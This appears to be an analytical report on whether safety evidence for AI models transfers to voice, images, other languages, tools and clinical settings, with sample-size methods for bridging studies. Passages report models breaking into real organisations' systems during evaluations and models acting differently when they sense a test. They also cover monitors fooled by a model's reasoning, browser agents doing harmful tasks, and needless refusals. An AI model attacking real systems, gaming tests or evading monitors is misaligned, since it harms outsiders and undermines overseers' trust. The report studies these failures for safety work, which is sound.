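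Other researchers report that modalities share more of their safety neurons. *SafeNexus* (2026) describes a compact set common to all the modalities it tested, and masking these neurons weakened refusals in every one. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) found moderate overlap across both modalities and languages. The findings conflict less than they appear to, because *SafeNexus* kept only neurons that appeared in every modality, whereas Li and colleagues looked for neurons that respond specifically to pictures. Both results would be expected if a model recognises danger differently in text and pictures but uses the same mechanism to refuse.

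Safety mechanisms may also be more complex for pictures than for text. Li and colleagues found that removing five directions from Qwen2.5-VL's internal numbers had almost the full effect they could obtain for text, while for pictures the effect kept growing up to 50 directions. They caution that this doesn't prove all visual safety mechanisms are so spread out. But it suggests that nobody can yet inspect a few parts of a model and certify that it will refuse dangerous pictures.

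### Dangers that only the voice reveals

A speaker's voice or the background sound can also change which answer is safe, even when the words are harmless. For example, an assistant might reasonably tell an adult how to replace a ceiling light bulb but should tell a child to ask an adult. Wang and colleagues tested such cases by changing the voice or background sound and keeping the words the same. They reminded the models beforehand that these sounds might matter. They counted a response as safe only if the model mentioned the relevant voice or sound and then warned the speaker or declined.

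They also asked each model directly about the cue, for example whether the speaker was a child or an adult, and repeated the requests with the cue written out in words. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro, which had the best overall score in the study.

| Cue | Identified the cue when asked | Safe response to the sound | Safe response to the written cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 83% | 40% | 85% |
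| Child in the background | 85% | 43% | 75% |
| Slurred speech | 93% | 76% | 92% |
| Angry voice | 64% | 16% | 32% |

Gemini 3 Pro could usually identify a child's voice and the appropriate response, but it still answered most of the children as if they were adults. Qwen3-Omni identified a child's voice 90% of the time but responded safely only 0.5% of the time. GPT-4o's audio version directly answered every request made in a child's voice. The results for anger were different, because Gemini 3 Pro often responded badly even when the anger was written out.

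Many of these situations are mild, and a child who hears how to change a light bulb may come to no harm. The failures matter more because they show what text tests leave out. On the clinic's line, slurred speech might mean that the caller is having a stroke, and a child's voice might mean that no adult in the house can come to the phone. Tests with typed requests could not show whether the assistant responds to either.

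Most of the speech in these tests was synthetic, so Wang and colleagues had three adults record some of the same scripts. Average results for recorded and synthetic speech differed by about three percentage points at most on the four safety and privacy cues. This is reassuring about the synthesiser, but the recordings did not cover child voices, slurred speech or unscripted speech. The researchers also discarded any synthetic clip in which a transcription program got more than 5% of the words wrong, which removed 9% of the clips with African English accents and 7% of those with Indian English accents. That was sensible for isolating one cue at a time, but a clinic's software would also have to handle callers whose speech it transcribes poorly.

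### GPT-Live and the move to recorded speech

For its newer voice models, OpenAI built tests around the way people actually use voice. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), dated 8 July, covers GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version. Both can listen and speak at the same time and pass harder work to other OpenAI models. The card is one of the fullest public examples of bridging evidence for a new modality, and far more informative about behaviour than Google's cards for its audio models. (OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has since added a card for GPT-Live-1.1.)

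OpenAI used two sets of difficult prompts. It took one from recordings of users who had agreed to share their conversations. It wrote the other based on its safety policies and turned those prompts into synthetic speech. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with the voice model it replaced. Higher scores are safer.

| Category | Recorded users: old model | Recorded users: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech: old model | Synthetic speech: GPT-Live-1 |
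|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

The tests with synthetic speech and with recorded users agree on illicit behaviour and self-harm, but not on mental health or emotional reliance, where a user comes to depend on the assistant for support. On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 did much better than its predecessor with synthetic speech but slightly worse with recorded users, though OpenAI reports that the drop was not statistically significant. On mental health, it improved greatly with synthetic speech but showed no improvement with recorded users.

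OpenAI says the synthetic prompts cover clear risks, including rare ones, while real users are more ambiguous, talk for longer and sometimes keep pushing the model towards an unsafe answer. The synthetic score therefore shows that the model has learned the policy, while the recorded score is closer to how it handles real users. Together with the human recordings by Wang and colleagues, this suggests that a realistic conversation may matter more than a realistic voice. OpenAI's guide to testing voice agents similarly recommends starting with single requests and moving from synthetic audio to saved recordings.

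The tests have other limits. OpenAI built them around cases that the old models handled badly, so a new model with different faults would look better even if it were no safer overall. This makes the lack of improvement on emotional reliance more worrying. OpenAI says it transcribed the recorded audio before generating the response. If the model received only the transcript, the test used real conversations without their accents, tone or noise. OpenAI also compared the model with an older voice model, so the results do not measure how much safety was lost between text and speech.

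In addition to the scores, OpenAI had testers look for problems specific to voice, with the surrounding safeguards switched off. They tested childlike voices, impersonation, identifying a speaker or their sensitive traits from their voice, scams, and distorted audio, along with self-harm and emotional reliance. OpenAI says that the models handled voice cloning and impersonation acceptably from the start, and that later rounds of testing confirmed its fixes for sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, but it gives no rates for any of these.

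The safeguards also differ from those for text. Monitors check the conversation as it happens and can interrupt the model, play a spoken safety message, show written sources of support or end the conversation. A caller to the clinic could not see the written support, and hanging up could be the worst response to someone in danger. Three weeks after launch, OpenAI added an inaudible marker to supported audio so that people can check whether it came from its models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Text refusals are no evidence about the risk to people who later hear a recording.

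OpenAI left out some tests of severe risks for GPT-Live. It did not test whether the models could speed up AI research, because they scored lower than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several measures of intelligence. This argument from a stronger model to a weaker one is reasonable here. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's reason was that the models could not run code and had little direct access to tools, and it promised to reassess before giving them more access. For biological and chemical weapons, it relied on the safeguards of the stronger models that do the delegated work, and on monitors that can end a call.

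Delegation is the weak point in the last argument. The voice model controls what reaches the stronger model, and under OpenAI's developer guide it must preserve the user's intent. If it turned an alarming request into a bland one, the stronger model might not refuse it. OpenAI rightly ran its published tests with delegation switched on, but none of the reported categories covers biological weapons specifically. The setting has also changed since July. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) announced in September that outside developers could build the model into their own apps and business systems.

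### Model type, training and realism

The results from Li and colleagues do not support the claim that joint training guarantees that refusals carry over, so a developer cannot use them to settle the question by describing its model's design. When the danger was only in the picture, the four jointly trained models refused 61% of requests on average and the six with attached encoders refused 68%. Refusal rates varied much more within each group than between the two averages. Qwen3.5-9B refused 93% of these requests, while its "thinking" variant, which reasons before it answers, refused 51%.

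Safety training in the new modality probably matters more than a model's basic design. Qwen3-VL-8B did far better than the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although both have attached encoders, and the training by Zhang and colleagues closed most of the gap without changing any model's basic design. Models that also produce images differ the most. *UniSAFE* (2026) found no sign of working refusals in any of the open models it tested, while leading commercial models did refuse. Some of those refusals came from the model and others from a surrounding system that blocked the request, so the two kinds support different claims in a safety case.

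More refusals are not always an improvement. *AOR-Bench* (2026) found that audio models often refuse harmless requests, partly because they make too little use of the background context, and that instructions that emphasised safety generally made this worse. For example, a parent who phones a clinic to ask how much of a medicine would be dangerous for a toddler needs an answer. Developers who fix a model's failure to refuse harmful requests should also measure needless refusals in the new modality, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o.

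The remaining disagreement comes mostly from what each test changed. OpenAI kept the dangerous words and had a synthesiser read them aloud, and the refusal rate barely changed. Zhang and colleagues split the request between text and a picture, and the refusal rate fell by 22 to 41 points. Wang and colleagues used requests whose wording gave no sign of danger, and even the best model usually missed the danger when the only sign was a child's voice. OpenAI's result is a fair basis for bridging evidence on how the telephone assistant handles plainly worded dangerous requests. No text result covers a child's voice or slurred speech, so the developer would have to gather new evidence for those cases.

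## Does safety evidence carry over to new users, tools and settings?

Adding speech changes the product itself, but a clinic can put an existing voice assistant on its telephone line without changing the model. The danger still changes, because the callers are ill, mistakes can do more harm, and the assistant can now write to an appointment book. The second factual question that divides the four positions is how much an unchanged model's safety depends on where and how people use it. The less its safety depends on this, the more of the old evidence the developer can keep.

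### A sepsis alarm in a new hospital

Hospitals faced this problem before they had language models. Epic, which sells record-keeping software to American hospitals, offers a program that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the program on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported that the program gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. In Michigan the figure was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. At a threshold Epic recommended, the program missed two thirds of patients with sepsis, yet raised an alarm in 18% of all stays.

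The two evaluations used different definitions of sepsis, which may explain part of the gap. Missed cases and false alarms are expected failures for such a program. The new hospital changed how often they happened, and the researchers could measure this from old records without putting a patient at risk.

### Patients who use a model that knows the answer

A language model's performance also depends on what users tell it and what they do with its answers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial that measures the model's knowledge separately from the user's success. Three doctors wrote ten cases, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might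 explain the symptoms.

The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in these situations, and randomly assigned each person to one of three language models or to a control group. People in the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models.

| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
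|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer when it received the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the conversation between participant and model | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who had a model (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). Participants with a model were also no better than the control group at choosing a course of action. They chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, compared with 56.3% for the models alone.

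The table shows two separate losses. Participants often left out something the model needed, as in the first messages of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, and then had trouble using what the model told them. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation. Of these, 34% were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions in participants' final answers, so participants could barely tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

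Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models medical exam questions on the same topics, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. They also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients got better results than the real people, and their results varied less realistically and were only weakly correlated with the human ones. Simulated callers may therefore be a poor substitute for real ones when a developer tests a telephone line.

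The participants were pretending to be ill, and all three models date from 2024. A newer model that asks better questions might lose less information. But a higher exam score is not evidence that it does, so finding out requires testing it with people.

When the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous capability, however, the gap between expert testers and ordinary users strengthens the evidence. If experts cannot get useful help with a biological weapon from the model, novices are even less likely to.

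### Other languages

The developer tested the assistant only in English, but some of the clinic's callers will not speak English. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated dangerous requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages for each request, they got harmful answers from GPT-4 to 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the experiment showed that a model can refuse nearly all dangerous requests in one language and still answer many of them in another.

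A broader exercise in 2025 tested two open models under more ordinary conditions. Government testers from several countries, led by Singapore's AI safety institute, gave the models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. How well the safeguards worked depended on the language and the type of harm. The automated graders' scores did not always match those of human reviewers, so a developer that translates its English tests also has to check that its grader works in the new language.

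The likely explanation, as with pictures, is that refusal training may contain very few examples in Telugu. The developer at least knows what to look for, because it can translate the old requests and count the refusals again.

### Long conversations and urgent symptoms

Many safety tests consist of a single request or a short exchange. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, OpenAI said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicidal thoughts, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

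A long conversation is riskier than a short one even if the safeguards do not weaken. If each reply has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 1% in a conversation of ten replies and about 18% in one of 200 (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). A developer can calculate this from its old results, but it has to test long conversations to learn whether the chance per reply also rises.

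Short tests can also lead developers to work on the wrong problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single requests than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal drugs. In conversations of several turns, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and covert influence campaigns. A developer that had tested only single requests would have worked on drug requests and missed the problems with surveillance and influence campaigns.

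The clinic's main worry is that the assistant will miss an emergency. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested for this in ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant for consumers, and published the results in February 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers presented each in 16 variations, for example with or without a relative who played down the symptoms. The assistant recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but sometimes advised patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, a relative's reassurance made it much more likely to change its advice, usually towards less urgent care.

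The test used written cases, so it missed the drop in performance that Bean and colleagues found when real people describe their symptoms. A worried caller might leave out a crucial symptom, or ignore the advice and call an ambulance. The test also covered only one version of a product that OpenAI can update at any time. Still, it measured what a clinic would want to know, which neither refusals of dangerous requests nor scores on medical exams could have shown.

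### From answers to actions

On Anthropic's standard safety tests, Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5. Anthropic also tested it as an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. When it wrote code or operated a computer without the extra safeguards that protect the product in normal use, it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in the comparison. It also helped most often with legitimate security work and with tasks that could serve good or bad ends, so it may simply be more willing to act, which most customers would welcome.

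Anthropic used different requests in the two kinds of test, so its results do not show how far refusals fall when a model gains tools. A 2024 experiment, *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents*, isolated the effect better by giving models the same harmful instructions in chat and when they controlled a web browser. The models refused the instructions in chat but often carried them out in the browser. When people reworded the instructions to get round refusals, an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks and one built on o1-preview attempted 63. Both models are old, but a plausible reason for the gap also applies to newer ones. Refusal training has mostly used conversations, and a harmful task for an agent can consist of many steps that each look harmless.

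Tools also make a failure worse. If a chatbot wrongly tells a patient that an appointment is unnecessary, the patient can ask someone else, but if the clinic's assistant cancels the appointment, the patient may not find out until the day of the visit. The developer's old tests could not have detected this failure because the assistant had no appointment book at the time.

Using a language model to control a robot adds a risk of physical harm. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, a 2025 paper from King's College London and Carnegie Mellon University, tested how several language models judged tasks for a robot. Every model approved at least one task that could seriously harm someone. The models generally accepted an instruction to take away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane, which may feel similar to having a leg broken for someone who depends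 on it.

The study tested the models' judgements rather than actual robots, which might have failed to carry out the tasks or had other protections. But it shows why a list of dangerous requests written for a chatbot is not enough to test a model that controls a robot. "Take the cane away" contains no dangerous information, so a tester thinking about explosives and malware would have no reason to include it.

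### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

Developers test agents largely in simulations, so that mistakes do no damage. In 2026, several of Anthropic's tests accidentally showed how its models behave when a test meant to be simulated reaches real systems. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident its first search had missed. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

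The four incidents involved four models and seven test runs. In each run, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but the outside company that built the tests had configured them wrongly, so the model could reach real systems. Anthropic had switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

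In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real organisations because they mistook them for part of the exercise. By September, it no longer fully accepted this explanation. It identified two faults in the models, recklessness in pursuing a task and "biased reasoning", meaning they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. To test this, researchers restarted it from points in the original run with clearer signs that its surroundings were real. It acknowledged possible harm more often but usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to recognise a real system. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised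 that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic writes that it had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its pre-release tests. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. It has since built one and measured, over 150 simulated runs, how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

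| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

Another AI system adjusted each exercise to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in practice. The percentages therefore do not estimate how often the models would behave this way in ordinary use. The results do show that a test can reveal the problem once someone knows what to test.

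In every harmful run, the model had described its surroundings as at least partly fake, and it was right. Let *b* be the chance that a model concludes its surroundings are fake, *h* the chance that it then does harm, and *k* the chance that it does harm after concluding they are real. The overall chance of harm is

*bh* + (1 − *b*)*k*

The formula shows why the simulated results do not carry over directly. Suppose a model concludes that its surroundings are fake in 90% of simulated runs and does harm in a third of those, but never does harm when it thinks its surroundings are real. The test would find harm in 30% of runs. In real use, the rate of harm would be about 3% if the model mistook reality for a simulation 10% of the time, and 20% if it did so 60% of the time. A simulation cannot measure how often the model would make that mistake, because in a simulation the model is right to conclude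 that its surroundings are fake. For Mythos 5, even this calculation may be too simple, since its stated view of its surroundings did not reliably determine what it did.

AISI had a similar incident with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and that in 9 of its 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results in other companies' models, and they advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation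 as simulated.

That advice is sound, because a model that misbehaves whenever it decides that nothing is real is safe only if it is never wrong about that. Counting all such misbehavior against a model would be unfair to some models, since a person who shoots enemies in a video game hasn't shown a willingness to kill. The fair test is whether the model had good reason to believe that nothing was real.

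A safeguard that works on one model's transcripts can fail on another's. Anthropic tested afterwards whether its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied most closely. The filters on its public models would have blocked all three. But a monitor that reviews transcripts after the event, built mainly to catch sabotage, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

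Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. The models had not changed, but the incidents in a new setting had shown that the earlier evidence supported less than the company had thought.

### When a model notices the test

Developers can test all the other shifts in this section directly, at least in principle, for example by recruiting Telugu speakers, running long conversations or connecting an appointment book. But they cannot test how a model behaves when the model is certain that nobody is testing it. If a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, the tests become a reference setting unlike any real use.

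Recent models do consider whether they are being evaluated. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening.

The figure is hard to interpret without the same figure for real use. If the model also considers whether it is being tested in 95% of real conversations, the thought does not help it tell tests from real use, and the tests may still be representative. If it does so in only 5% of them, it can distinguish the two very well. A model can also consider the possibility without acting on it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise distinguishes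 between whether a model is aware of a test and whether it behaves the same with and without that awareness. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity in its audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices became safer or by how much.

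Experiments that change only what a model is told give some idea of how much testing affects its behavior. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful requests to 35 open models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests, but with only 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response. If real users got the first rate and testers the second, harmful answers would be about 36% more common in real use than in the tests. However, compliance fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt described the situation as real, so the models may have been reacting to any sign that their answer mattered rather than to being tested.

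These fairly small models were not very good at recognising tests. Nayan and colleagues also found that some of those that seemed good at it were only recognising the format of a benchmark. Only one of the 15 correlations between their measures of awareness was significant. Models that were better at detecting tests tended to be less resistant to the effect of framing. They conclude that no single awareness score reliably predicts how safely a model will behave in real use.

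In one comparison, a newer and stronger model reacted more than an older one to being told that a task was part of a benchmark. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, because it took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task. There is also evidence against a large effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models that reason before answering behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

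The direction of the effect also varies. In these experiments, models mostly behaved better when they had reason to think someone was judging them. In Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises, models did harm only when they thought no real person could be hurt. A model can have both thoughts in the same test, so a developer may not know whether the test made the model look safer or more dangerous. The developer therefore cannot correct for awareness by adding a fixed percentage to the results.

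Awareness of being tested can also spoil a comparison between two models, which is the basis of most arguments for carrying evidence over. Suppose an older model gives harmful answers to 5% of dangerous requests in real use and 4% in tests. A newer model's rate is 6% in real use but only 2% in tests, because it recognises tests more often. The newer model would look safer in tests although it is more dangerous in real use. The comparison would still be valid if awareness lowered both models' rates equally, but newer models generally seem to be more aware.

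Possible test awareness has already made some safety results hard to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the recreated incidents, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

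A model may behave differently in tests than in real use. A developer can reduce this problem by making tests more realistic, for example by replaying recorded conversations, and by comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in a sample of real use. It can also vary the cues that could reveal to the model that it is being tested. If the results barely change, the evidence is more likely to carry over. For rare and severe harms, there may be no real cases to compare, so claims about how the model behaves in those cases remain weaker than the test scores make them appear.

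### Known failures and new ones

When a new setting only makes a known failure more or less common, the developer can reuse much of its old evidence. If *w* is the share of conversations of a certain kind and *f* is the failure rate in them, those failures occur in *w* × *f* of all conversations. Suppose 1 in 200 conversations in the app concerns a medical emergency and the assistant mishandles 2% of those, or 1 in 10,000 conversations overall. If 1 in 10 of the clinic's calls is an emergency and *f* stays at 2%, the assistant mishandles an emergency in 1 in 500 calls, which is 20 times the app's rate with no change to the model. A small new test can check whether *f* is still 2%.

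Other changes create a failure for which the developer has no *f* and cannot get one by recalculating the old results. Most of the shifts involve both kinds of change.

| Change of setting | Known failure whose rate changes | New failure |
|---|---|---|
| New hospital, same task | Missed cases and false alarms | Usually none |
| New language | Dangerous requests that the model should refuse | Few, though a mistranslated dose is possible |
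| Longer conversations | Lapses in refusals and crisis advice | Dependence that builds up over weeks |
| Patients instead of expert testers | Wrong advice | Good advice that the patient misunderstands or ignores |
| Tools | Harmful requests that the model carries out | Harmful actions that nobody requested |
| Control of a robot | Approval of plainly violent instructions | Injury from an instruction that is harmless as text |

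The boundary depends partly on how broadly someone words the failure, as it does when the FDA asks whether a device raises a different question of safety. "Gives bad advice", for example, covers almost everything in the table. It is more useful to check whether the old tests could have recorded the failure if it had happened. A test of refusals in English can record a failure to refuse in Telugu once someone translates the prompts, but no version of it could record a cancelled appointment.

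By this check, bridging evidence is mostly suitable when the language or hospital changes. When the change involves tools, robots or untrained users, the developer more often has to start again on at least some claims. A clinic that connects a general assistant to its telephone line and appointment book makes several of these changes at once. This is like a doctor prescribing a drug off-label, without good evidence for the new use, to a patient who already takes several other drugs.

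## How much new data a bridging study needs

Recalculating an old failure rate for a new mix of users, as with the clinic's emergency calls, gives the right result only if the assistant fails each group as often in the new setting as it did in the old one. A bridging study has to check this, and its size depends mostly on how rare the failure is and how small an increase the study has to rule out.

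### Reweighting the old results

Suppose the text assistant gives a harmful answer in 0.1% of conversations with ordinary users and 2% of conversations with users in distress. If 2% of the app's users are in distress, the overall rate is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 2% ≈ 0.14%

If 30% of the clinic's callers are in distress, the rate becomes

0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 2% = 0.67%

The clinic's rate is almost five times the app's.

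Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call this kind of sum a transport formula. With *P*₀ for probabilities in the reference setting and *P*₁ for those in the target setting, it is

*P*₁(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*₀(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × *P*₁(*z*)

Here *y* is the outcome (a harmful answer), *x* is the treatment (using the assistant), and *z* is the group a person belongs to. The "do" means someone sets *x* deliberately, as in an experiment, and Σ means summing over all the groups. The formula weights each group's failure rate from the old setting by the group's size in the new one. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can reweight the Los Angeles results by New York's ages.

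That assumption fails if the researchers choose the wrong groups. Suppose they record language skill instead of age, and skill matters only because it tends to vary with age. New Yorkers may be much older than people in Los Angeles with the same language skill, and so respond differently.

A developer could easily make the same mistake with "distress". Suppose the label covers mild distress, where the assistant fails 0.5% of the time, and acute distress, where it fails 5% of the time. In the app, two thirds of distressed users have mild distress, which gives the average of 2%. If two thirds of the clinic's distressed callers have acute distress, the average is 3.5%, and the overall failure rate is 1.12% instead of 0.67%.

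The text results alone could not have shown this. Pearl and Bareinboim show that two different causal explanations can fit the same data and still require different formulas. The groups should also be based on people's state before the assistant affects them. If a slow assistant upsets its callers, the number of upset callers depends partly on the assistant, and the formula above no longer applies.

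Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers readily list threats to their conclusions in public but keep their assumptions private. A safety case should state its assumption openly, for example that the assistant still fails 2% of distressed callers. The bridging study can then concentrate on checking that number, because distressed callers account for about 90% of the expected failures at the clinic. To estimate the overall failure rate as precisely as possible with a fixed number of tests, the developer should divide the tests among groups in proportion to each group's share of callers times √(*f*(1 − *f*)), where *f* is the group's failure rate. About two thirds of the tests would then go to distressed callers.

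### Ruling out an unacceptable increase

A study that finds no significant difference between text and voice may have been too small to detect one. A non-inferiority test, such as the one used in NOR-SWITCH, instead assumes that the new version is worse by at least the non-inferiority margin until the data rule that out, as *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated both approaches for an updated model with 32 groups of tasks. In one group, the true loss was only a tenth larger than the permitted loss, so it was hard to detect. A rule that blocked the update only if it detected harm released it in 99.7% of trials, and a non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%. The first rule can also miss large losses. In another of their calculations, with a true loss of 0.20, a permitted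 loss of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.10, it releases the update 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the non-inferiority test.

For two failure rates, the approximate number of prompts needed in each modality is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / *m*²

Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the expected failure rates in text and voice, and *m* is the margin. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly passing a voice version whose true increase equals the margin to 2.5%. Setting *z*₂ to 1.28 gives a voice version that is no worse than text a 90% chance of passing. If both failure rates are 1% and the margin is half a percentage point, then

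*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.0198 / 0.005² ≈ 8,300

Public safety tests are often much smaller. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) discusses two, with 250 and 313 prompts. On the smaller one, OpenAI's o1 gave about 232 correct responses and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 222, a difference that could be due to chance. With 313 prompts per modality and the same error rates as above, the smallest usable margin is about 2.6 points, so a 1% failure rate could more than triple and still fall within the margin.

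A study can be small if it only has to detect a large effect. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested whether an added safety layer made chatbots respond more appropriately to people at risk. It needed only 197 risky conversations per model because it was designed to detect an effect about as large as a rise from 50% to 60%.

### Matched prompts

The developer can often save tests by giving both versions the same prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why. If *A* and *B* are the two versions' scores on a prompt, the variance of the average difference is

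[Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)] / *n*

The covariance, Cov(*A*, *B*), is positive if the two versions tend to fail on the same prompts, which makes the comparison more precise.

For pass-or-fail results with equal failure rates, the sample size becomes (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *d* / *m*², where *d* is the share of prompts on which exactly one version fails. If both versions fail 1% of the time and half of their failures are on the same prompts, *d* is 1%.

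| Margin | Different prompts, number per modality | Same prompts, half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 33,300 | 16,800 |
| 0.5 points | 8,300 | 4,200 |
| 1 point | 2,100 | 1,050 |

If four fifths of the failures coincide across text and voice, 1,700 prompts are enough for a margin of half a point. If the voice failures are unrelated to the text failures, matching barely reduces the number of prompts needed. A small pilot study can show which case is closer to the truth. Matching works only for dangers that exist in both modalities, and a child's voice, for example, has no equivalent in text.

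These figures assume that the prompts are independent. If the assistant mishandles a request read aloud in one voice, it will probably mishandle the same request in other voices, so ten voices reading one request are not ten independent tests. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the true error is twice the reported one, the developer needs four times as many prompts, or about 33,000 instead of 8,300. A useful check is to compare two samples of answers from the same model, where any difference must be noise.

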